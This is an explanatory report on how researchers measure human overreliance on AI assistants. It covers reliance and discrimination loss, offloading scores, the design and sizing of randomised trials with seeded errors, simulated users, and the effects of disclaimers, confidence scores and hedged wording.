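The traditional measures can contradict each other. Suppose people using design A score 88.5% with the assistant, but would have scored 80% without it, and the assistant alone would have scored 90%. They would have done better to follow it more, yet 14 of their 23 remaining errors come from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that they follow it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes such contradictions to a definition that mixes two separate problems: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and following it about the right amount but in the wrong cases.

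One method compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, uses it perfectly, and must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. It looks only at cases where the two answers differ. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI, and the appropriate level is the share in which the ideal decision-maker would. Overreliance means that the person's level is above the appropriate one. By this definition, a person can accept many wrong answers from the AI without overrelying on it.

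For example, suppose the paralegal and the assistant disagree on 100 contracts, and exactly one of the two is right about each. The assistant is right on 45 of the 50 contracts with standard wording, and the paralegal is right on 40 of the 50 with handwritten amendments.

- Always following the assistant gives 55 right answers, and always following the paralegal gives 45. The better of the two, 55, is the *baseline*.
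- The ideal decision-maker follows the assistant on standard contracts and the paralegal on amended ones, which gives 45 + 40 = 85 right answers. This is the *benchmark*. The gap of 30 between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the two could add.
- The paralegal actually follows the assistant on 40 standard contracts and 20 amended ones. At the same success rates she can expect 65 right answers.
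- An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the assistant 60 times, as she did, would choose all 50 standard contracts and ten amended ones, and would expect 79.

The paralegal falls 20 answers short of the benchmark. Six of those come from following the assistant 60 times when 50 would have been best. Guo and colleagues call this *reliance loss*, and dividing it by the gap of 30 gives 0.20. The other 14 come from following the assistant on the wrong contracts. This is *discrimination loss*, and dividing it by the same gap gives about 0.47.

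Now suppose the company adds a warning, and she follows the assistant on 35 standard contracts and 15 amended ones. Her reliance level is now right, at 50 out of 100, so her reliance loss is zero. But she can expect only 64 right answers, one fewer than before. All of her loss is now discrimination loss, which the warning has not reduced.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so a design that only made people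 follow it less often would have helped little.

In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' first answers. Such an experiment cannot show whether a design helps people combine their judgement with the AI's. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Answering before seeing the AI's prediction reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss, a difference that was not visible in the original accuracy figures.

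Unlike the other measures, this method scores every mistake by how much value it loses, so choosing the wrong option hardly counts when two options are about equally good. But the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. An ideal decision-maker fitted to the experiment's own data would in effect know the answer to every question, which makes the benchmark too high and the discrimination loss too large. Guo and colleagues used this high benchmark for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and reached the same conclusions. The method also applies only to choices between two answers, so it can't be used when someone rewrites half of an AI's draft. It also can't distinguish people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves.

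### When there is no single answer to accept

Much of what people do with AI assistants is writing, programming or analysis, where nobody simply accepts or rejects an output. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over. Software records the person's keystrokes, clicks and screen, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps, such as "review CSS rules" or "send prompt". For each step that involved an AI tool, a model then writes out the steps an average person would have needed to reach the same result without it. If *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* the number in the reconstructed version, then:

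Offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

Suppose a programmer takes 150 steps, 20 of them with AI, and the model estimates that those 20 would have taken 120 steps by hand. The reconstructed version has 130 + 120 = 250 steps, so the programmer saved 100 of 250 steps, which gives a score of 0.4.

To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group. The paper reports this as a 43% increase, although the two averages imply about 46%. The one-hour group also reused AI output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour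 group.

The researchers stress that simpler measures did not separate the groups. AI wrote 15.2% of the final code in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the other. This relative difference was larger than the one in the offloading score, but the share varied so much between people that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, against 0.018 for the offloading score). With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that one measure is better than the other. The offloading score also depends on a model's estimate of how an average person would have worked. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these estimates plausible, but a plausible estimate can still be wrong for a particular programmer.

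The larger limitation is that the offloading score does not measure errors. A programmer who delegates most of the work and receives flawless code can score the same as one who receives code full of bugs. Checking the code lowers the score because it adds steps to both versions. If the programmer above spent 50 more steps testing the code, the score would fall from 0.4 to about 0.33, whether or not the tests found any bugs.

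Padmakumar and colleagues suggest combining the score with an outcome that matters. They used ten questions about how each programmer's own code worked. Programmers who offloaded more understood their code slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code, some of them because they had used the AI to learn. Excluding people who don't fit a trend always makes it look stronger, so the weaker correlation is the safer figure. Those 11 people are also a good reason not to call a high score overreliance.

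Text similarity is another measure for writing tasks. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story, with AI suggestions for some of the tasks, and measured how closely the results matched the suggestions in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text more similar to it. But the researchers had checked all the suggestions for accuracy, so there were no errors to accept, and they call what they measured "adoption". To measure overreliance on an AI draft, an experimenter would have to plant known mistakes in it and count how many remain in the final version.

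### What researchers measure in practice

The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed varied widely in their measures. Final accuracy was the most common, used in 16. Thirteen reported an overreliance measure but only eight reported underreliance, so several could not have shown whether people had just become more suspicious of the AI. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, eight used agreement rates and eight used switch rates. The review excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider field probably measures overreliance less well.

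Attempts to improve reliance had equally mixed results. The review counts seven experiments with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. These counts are a poor guide to whether design changes work, partly because the experiments measured different things and partly because the negative group includes influences, such as task difficulty, that are not design changes. Of the 22 experiments, 20 recruited people with no particular expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI system. Almost all set questions with fixed answers, so it is unclear how well the measures apply to generative AI.

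Twenty of the experiments also asked people to rate things like their trust in the system, their confidence or the usefulness of the advice. These ratings are easy to collect, and a company may be tempted to offer them as proof that its design works. Raees and Papangelis object that a person can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about relying on an AI system with what they did. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. That figure is for agreement with the AI in general, and doesn't show how well the ratings predict whether people agreed with it when it was wrong.

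The hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that reliance can differ between groups that report similar trust in the AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, participants who saw explanations followed the advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for those who didn't. The two groups rated their trust in the AI at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

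## What experiment would show that a design reduces overreliance?

To find out whether a redesign reduces overreliance, a company needs a randomised trial in which it knows which of the assistant's answers are wrong. Suppose the maker of the café owner's assistant plans to show the relevant contract clause in a panel beside every date the assistant gives. Users may say they like the panel without catching any more wrong dates. Drawing on their work with Microsoft products, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* that measures against overreliance can backfire, and they consider it essential to test them with users.

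### Building the trial

The company randomly assigns people to three groups, called arms. One uses the current assistant, one uses the assistant with the panel, and one answers the same questions from the contracts alone. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and attitude to AI, so the design is the likely cause of any large difference in results. The company should randomise people rather than individual questions, because someone who has used the panel once may read the next contract more carefully without it.

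The group without AI shows whether the assistant helps at all, since people could do better with the panel than with the current design and still do worse than if they had read the contract themselves. It also shows how hard each question is. If 40% of people working alone get a deadline wrong, some of those who accept the assistant's wrong date would have been wrong anyway. A fourth group could use the current design with a sentence asking people to check carefully, because the panel isn't worth building if that sentence works at least as well.

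Experts need to agree beforehand on the right answer to every question. The company prepares two replies to each question, one correct and one with a deliberate error, and randomly assigns which version each participant sees. This keeps the wrong replies from clustering on the hardest contracts. Each person might judge 20 replies, five of them wrong. Both AI groups should draw on the same set of replies, because the company is testing the panel, not the model.

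The seeded errors should resemble the ones the assistant really makes. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* advises product teams to establish what kinds of mistakes occur, how often, and how hard users find them to spot. It suggests systematic measurement, user feedback and red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail). If the assistant usually counts the notice period from the wrong day, an obviously wrong deadline, such as one in 1926, won't show whether users catch its usual mistake. The seeded errors should also include omissions, such as a list of deadlines that leaves out the notice date.

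Before the trial starts, the company publishes the outcomes it will measure:

- the share of seeded errors that people catch
- the share of right replies that they reject
- the share of final answers that are right
- the time they take

Before the experiment begins, the company also has to define what counts as catching an error. A participant who types "looks odd" but still enters the wrong date has not caught it. The company has to define success in advance too, because if it chooses the outcome afterwards, it can usually find something that improved. Success might mean, for instance, that overreliance falls and the false alarm rate rises by no more than five percentage points.

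The analysis should report how long people spend on each answer, because the panel might work only by making them take twice as long, and users in a hurry would then ignore it. It should also report how many people in each group quit. If the panel drives away impatient participants, those who remain will look more careful even if the panel had no effect on them.

This format doesn't suit chat assistants perfectly because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people use them over several turns and may accept one part of an answer while doubting another. With fixed replies, a participant can't check a date by asking which clause it came from. The company could let the assistant respond live after the seeded reply, but it would then have to record whether the participant found the error or the assistant withdrew it.

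### How many people the trial needs

Suppose people using the current design accept 40% of wrong replies, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 30%. It tolerates a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. (Statisticians call these the significance level and the power.) If p₁ and p₂ are the two overreliance rates, the number of independent error trials needed in each arm is:

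n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

An error trial is one person judging one wrong reply. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

The company could recruit 353 people per arm and show each person one error. Showing each person five errors would be cheaper, but five judgements by one person carry less information than five by different people, because some people check everything and others check nothing. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's results are. At zero, they are no more alike than results from different people. With *m* errors per person, the required number of trials grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation. If the correlation is 0.2 and each person sees five errors, the factor is 1.8.

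| Errors each person judges | Error trials per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 636 | 127 |
| 10 | 989 | 99 |
| 20 | 1,695 | 85 |

The trial needs at least about 71 people per arm, however many errors each person judges, so lengthening sessions soon stops reducing the required sample by much. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more people. A fall from 40% to 35% would require about 528 people per arm, with each person judging five errors.

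Ruling out a rise in the false alarm rate can require even more people. Suppose people reject 10% of right replies under both designs, and the company wants to rule out a rise of more than five percentage points. With the same power and correlation, and 15 right replies per person, it needs about 143 people per arm. A trial sized only for overreliance would be slightly too small to show that people had not simply become more suspicious.

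The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, though the number varied widely. A three-arm experiment of that size would have about 103 people in each arm, which is too few for the five-error trial in the table.

Waiting for real errors would be impractical. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, the company would need about 31,800 replies per arm to collect 636 errors, and experts would have to check every reply to find them. Each of the 127 people would have to judge about 250 replies to see five errors, compared with 20 replies when errors are seeded.

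If every participant sees the same five errors, the result might apply only to those five, and recruiting more people doesn't fix that. Drawing each person's errors at random from a pool of 60 would support a broader claim.

### How often errors should appear

Seeding raises the share of wrong replies in this trial to a quarter, compared with one in 50 in ordinary use. People are more likely to miss things that turn up rarely, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect and have studied mostly in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

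Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion. Expertise doesn't remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 29 publications, note that radiologists and airport security officers show patterns similar to those of novices.

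Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that people demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. People therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity, or d′) changes much less. If the same holds for reading AI answers, a trial with frequent errors will overstate the share of errors people catch in daily use under either design. A difference in d′ between the designs should be a better guide to ordinary use. This is an inference from experiments with images, and checking a contract is a different kind of task.

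Users may also miss an assistant's rare errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. A short session in which the assistant makes many errors gives users' minds little time to wander, so it could understate the value of a design that restores their attention after an hour of correct answers.

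Participants may also shift their threshold based on what they learn about the error rate. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback on their accuracy. Epping's team also ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the cells in the unlabelled images were cancerous in every condition. People received feedback on a separate set of images, and the researchers varied how many of these showed cancerous cells. They also varied whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images.

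A practice round in which half the replies are wrong could make participants unusually suspicious before the trial begins. Participants should get only the feedback and information about the assistant's accuracy that real users would get. The company could also add two groups, one for each design, who see errors in only 5% of replies. Each person would have to judge 100 replies to see five errors, but the company would learn whether the panel still helps when errors are less common.

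Seeding errors in people's real work makes the setting more natural but doesn't solve this problem, because the extra errors change how people work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

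### Which errors to seed

Researchers designing a trial must also decide whether the AI's errors occur on easy or hard tasks. AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, and errors on easy tasks might put users off more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses beforehand.

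Participants first watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written prompts. Depending on the group, it failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. A random draw set the price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

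Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of about $0.05, so a large effect of difficulty on bids is unlikely in this setting. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

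People also reacted rather weakly to the number of errors. If the tool's success rate had carried over to the bidding tasks, the value of being able to use it would have fallen by 20 cents, from $0.45 after one error in ten to $0.25 after five. Bids fell by only six cents. However, participants wrote their own prompts in the second part, so they had reason to expect a different success rate.

Every AI group in a trial must see the same number of errors, because the number alone changes how much people want to use the tool. The experiment gives no reason to fill the trial with absurdly easy mistakes in the hope of a stronger reaction. But it measured willingness to pay, and participants learned whether each diagram was right, so it doesn't show which errors people would overlook if nobody pointed them out. The assistant's own error record is a better guide to the mix of errors to include.

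### Other ways the result can mislead

Most experiments ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. This is itself a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they accept an output. If every group in the trial must answer first, users of the current design get help they would not have in real use, and the panel being tested may appear to add little. Only four of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review showed the advice immediately, and some of those also used the answer-first procedure.

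If the product shows the assistant's reply immediately, the experiment should too. The company then can't tell whether a particular participant changed their mind, which some common measures require. The group without AI partly makes up for this by showing how often comparable people get each question right on their own. A separate group that answers before seeing the reply could supply the missing measures and show how much answering first changes behaviour.

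Paid online participants also differ from real users. They may rush because they are paid by the task, or check unusually carefully because they worry that poor work will be rejected, so it is hard to predict which way the results will be off. They also have no café or contract of their own at stake, and a bonus for correct answers raises the stakes only a little. About 45% of the experiments in the review used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The company should therefore run at least part of the trial with people who handle contracts.

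People also behave differently when they know someone is watching them. If a study is advertised as a test of whether people notice AI mistakes, participants will look for mistakes. The company can instead describe it as a study of how people work with contracts, then explain the seeded errors afterwards. In a real workplace, the company should tell staff in advance that test items may appear, and it must withdraw each seeded error before anyone acts on it.

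A new model can make the result out of date. Suppose the panel helps people catch 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If half of the old model's errors are obvious and half are subtle, people catch 50% of them. If only 10% of a new model's errors are obvious and the rest are subtle, people catch 26%, although neither the people nor the panel has changed.

The new model may still be safer. If it makes 10 errors per 1,000 answers and the old one made 40, people accept about seven wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 20. A company that reports detection separately for each kind of error can update its estimate when the mix of errors changes. If the new model makes a kind of error that the trial didn't include, the company needs new data.

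### Can tests without people replace the trial?

Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. A faster option is to test the model's behaviour alone. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults.

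The average score for correcting misinformation was 39.6%. This test measures whether the model points out a false statement in the user's message. It doesn't measure overreliance, which depends on whether the user notices the model's mistakes.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked the scoring with 468 people, who rated 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.583, compared with 0.320 for individual people's agreement with the average of the other raters. This supports using a model to score the replies, but it doesn't show that any reply changed what a user did. The researchers call for randomised trials of these behaviours and advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

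A benchmark like this is more useful for detecting changes in a model. For example, scores for keeping social boundaries fell from about 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. If a redesign depends on the model asking a question when a contract is ambiguous, a benchmark is an easy way to check whether a new version still asks.

A model may behave differently in a real conversation than when queried directly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers asked a model how to divide £97 between a participant and a charity, and it gave everything to the charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants in conversation, the amounts it suggested for the charity averaged £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Final donations did not differ between people advised by the model, people advised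 by a human and people who got no advice. Querying the model directly would have misrepresented its advice and could not have shown whether that advice affected donations.

A language model can also play the user. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared such simulations with an earlier experiment on 50 people. Each person saw the beginning of an AI answer, which sounded either certain or doubtful, and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up themselves.

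The best simulator's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Averaged over five subjects, people relied on 86.7% of answers with confident openings and 9.4% of those with doubtful ones, while the simulator's rates were 42.9% and 11.1%. The simulated effect was in the right direction but less than half as large, and the size matters to a company choosing how its assistant should express doubt.

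It did worse on the smaller differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, where its average error was 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu conclude that their results do not support replacing human measurements. They tested only fairly small open models, so today's best models may do better, but someone would have to show this against human data. The experiment also measured reliance in general, not whether people accept wrong answers.

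*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the term "heuristic validation" for a common way to validate simulated participants, which often means repeating a human experiment with a model and comparing the results. Wang and Hu's simulator would pass a loose version of this check because it responded to confident wording in the right direction. Success on an old experiment is also weak evidence about a new interface that no one has used yet.

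Simulated users are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators pushed back less often when an interaction went wrong, and many gave more favourable ratings than people did. This is a serious flaw in a test of overreliance, which measures whether people object to a wrong answer.

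Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that swapping only the model that played the user changed an AI agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The agent's success rate with US participants differed from its rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 points across difficulty levels. Some of that gap is probably an artefact of sorting tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs each, which could make a task look hard by chance. The gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). A company that relied on simulated users could therefore miss problems that affect some of its customers more than others.

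Usage logs come from real people, but they rarely show whether an answer was wrong or what the person did with it. The café owner's log would contain her question and the reply "1 December", but not her calendar. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. This could show that a redesign led to more checking, though more checking may not catch more errors.

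Researchers can detect some patterns of overreliance in chat histories reliably enough to be useful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) identifies emotional overreliance, such as compulsive or exclusive use, and validates its labels against human judgement. These patterns are visible in the conversation, but a factual error such as a wrong date can't be recognized from the conversation alone.

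Padmakumar and colleagues propose counting a new session as overreliance if its offloading score is above a threshold, even if nobody has tested the user's understanding. The evidence for this is thin. The score was only weakly related to understanding, and they could not find a threshold for the people who offloaded a lot and still understood their code.

Logs become more informative if the company randomly assigns real users to the two designs and has experts check a sample of the answers. But at a 2% error rate, this again requires 31,800 outputs per arm. A smaller audit is still worth doing before a trial because it shows which errors the assistant makes, and so which ones to seed.

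## Do warnings and displays of uncertainty help people catch errors?

Warnings and displays of uncertainty often make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI system, but people also tend to reject more right ones. Designers have four main options. A standing disclaimer puts the same caution beside every answer. A confidence score gives a number, such as "95% sure". Hedged wording expresses doubt within the sentence ("I'm not sure, but..."), and highlighting colours the least certain words.

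Confidence scores, hedges and highlights are meant to direct people's checking to the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if the signal tracks actual errors. If the café owner's assistant attaches "95% sure" to the wrong date, she has less reason to open the contract than if she had seen no score. She also has to notice the signal, act on it, and reach a more accurate answer than the assistant's. In two of the experiments below, people responded to an informative signal but gained nothing, because they had no better answer of their own.

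A disclaimer is the same on right and wrong answers, so it can't help people decide which ones to check. At best, it prompts them to check all answers more often.

### Disclaimers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false AI answers and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, with or without the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The notice did not change how much the students followed the advice.

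In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) got a better result. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right about half the time.

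One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a sentence asking them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw an "implicit answer", a form of cognitive forcing in which an argument points to an answer without stating it. The table gives the LSAT results for cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Design | Wrong advice resisted | Right advice rejected |
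|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% |
| Highlighting | 62% | 48% |
| Implicit answer | 63% | 42% |

Only the disclaimer group both followed more right advice and resisted more wrong advice. Bo and colleagues summarise the two columns as a ratio, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of one means people follow both equally often. The ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). Highlighting and implicit answers made people resist more wrong advice. People in those groups also rejected more right advice, but that increase was not statistically significant.

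This result is weak evidence for putting a disclaimer on everything. It comes from two questions and was the only significant improvement among 12 tests of the ratio across the designs and tasks. At the usual 5% threshold, one false positive in 12 tests would not be surprising. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. When the researchers counted people as following the jar advice only if they moved almost all the way to it, the disclaimer raised resistance to bad advice from 68% to 79%, while acceptance of good advice fell from 47% to 39%. The fall was not significant, but the pattern looks more like people growing suspicious of all advice than getting better at telling good advice from bad.

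The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve final accuracy on the LSAT questions. People got only 36.0% of their first answers right, so many of those who resisted wrong advice kept their own wrong answer. Across all the groups, accuracy rose to 46.1% after the advice. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

The typical participant also finished in under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer and suggest that disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best.

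Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in three domains, in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them verify errors. The café owner's assistant, for example, might warn her that it often misreads handwritten amendments. She would then know which contracts to check, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all of them. Blanchard and colleagues consider the evidence for such warnings limited so far.

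### Confidence scores

A confidence score can differ from answer to answer, so it can carry information that a disclaimer can't. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested one under favourable conditions. They asked 72 participants to predict whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, occupation and education. After 20 practice rounds, each participant made 40 predictions, and after each one chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Some groups made this choice without seeing the AI's prediction.

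Half the participants saw a confidence score showing how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's real success rates. When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score chose its prediction more often than those who didn't. Participants who saw no scores chose its predictions about equally often, whatever its confidence.

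Yet the scores did not make people's final predictions significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI was right 75% of the time, and the AI did better at every level of confidence. The cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too. A low score gave people a reason to fall back on their own judgement, but their own judgement was no improvement. (With only nine people in each of eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.)

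Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores may help more when people know things the system doesn't. The café owner can read her contract, which is a better source than the assistant's answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Bansal's team in which numerical confidence did improve performance on sentiment classification and question answering.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a survey in which people made more accurate decisions when the display overstated the model's confidence. This could happen if people were rejecting too much good advice. But overstating confidence is a poor general policy, because it would lead people into errors where the model is less accurate than they are.

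### Why a calibrated score can still miss errors

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time, answers marked 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, then calculate:

Calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

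Zero is perfect. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about contract deadlines and displays one of two scores.

| Displayed confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The calibration error is zero. A user who checks only the 100 answers marked 60% catches 40 of the 85 errors. Checking 100 answers at random would catch about eight or nine, so the display is useful. But the other 45 errors, more than half, are marked 95%, as are 855 right answers. The score doesn't help the user find those errors, and a user who previously checked some of the answers marked 95% may now stop.

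Overall calibration can also hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose 800 of the answers marked 95% are about standard contracts, and 785 of them are right. The other 100 are about contracts with handwritten amendments, and 70 of them are right. Overall, exactly 95% of the answers are right, but a café owner with an amended contract sees "95% sure" on an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

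An assistant could even mark all 1,000 answers "91.5% sure". That is the share it gets right overall, so its calibration error would again be zero, but the display would be no more useful than a disclaimer. Catching errors depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The uniform display has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the two-score display has an AUC of about 0.70.

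Calibration also varies by model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while a version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on short trivia questions. If a company displayed the raw confidence scores of all three, the same "80%" would encourage people to accept wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and to reject right ones from GPT-4o.

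How often a model guesses matters just as much. Suppose two assistants each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, without hedging, and don't know the answers to the other 100. The first hedges on 90 of those and states 10 wrong guesses plainly, so about 1.1% of its plain answers are wrong and users can reasonably learn to accept them. The second hedges on only 40 and states 60 wrong guesses plainly, so about 6.3% of its plain answers are wrong. If a company replaces the first model with the second and keeps the same interface, users who have learned to accept plain answers will accept 60 wrong ones per 1,000 questions instead of 10.

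### Hedged wording

Most users of chat assistants never see a confidence score, so they have to judge the system's confidence from its prose. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

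Longer explanations also misled people. In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct.

Because the wording strongly affected people's estimates, Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if it matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing data, keeping only the cases in which, by chance, unsure wording had accompanied low confidence or sure wording had accompanied high confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

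However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but mostly lacked the knowledge to answer the questions without help, much like the people predicting incomes in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

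In a preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. One group had no AI. The others saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The experiment therefore tested how people react to expressions of doubt, not whether a model can express doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

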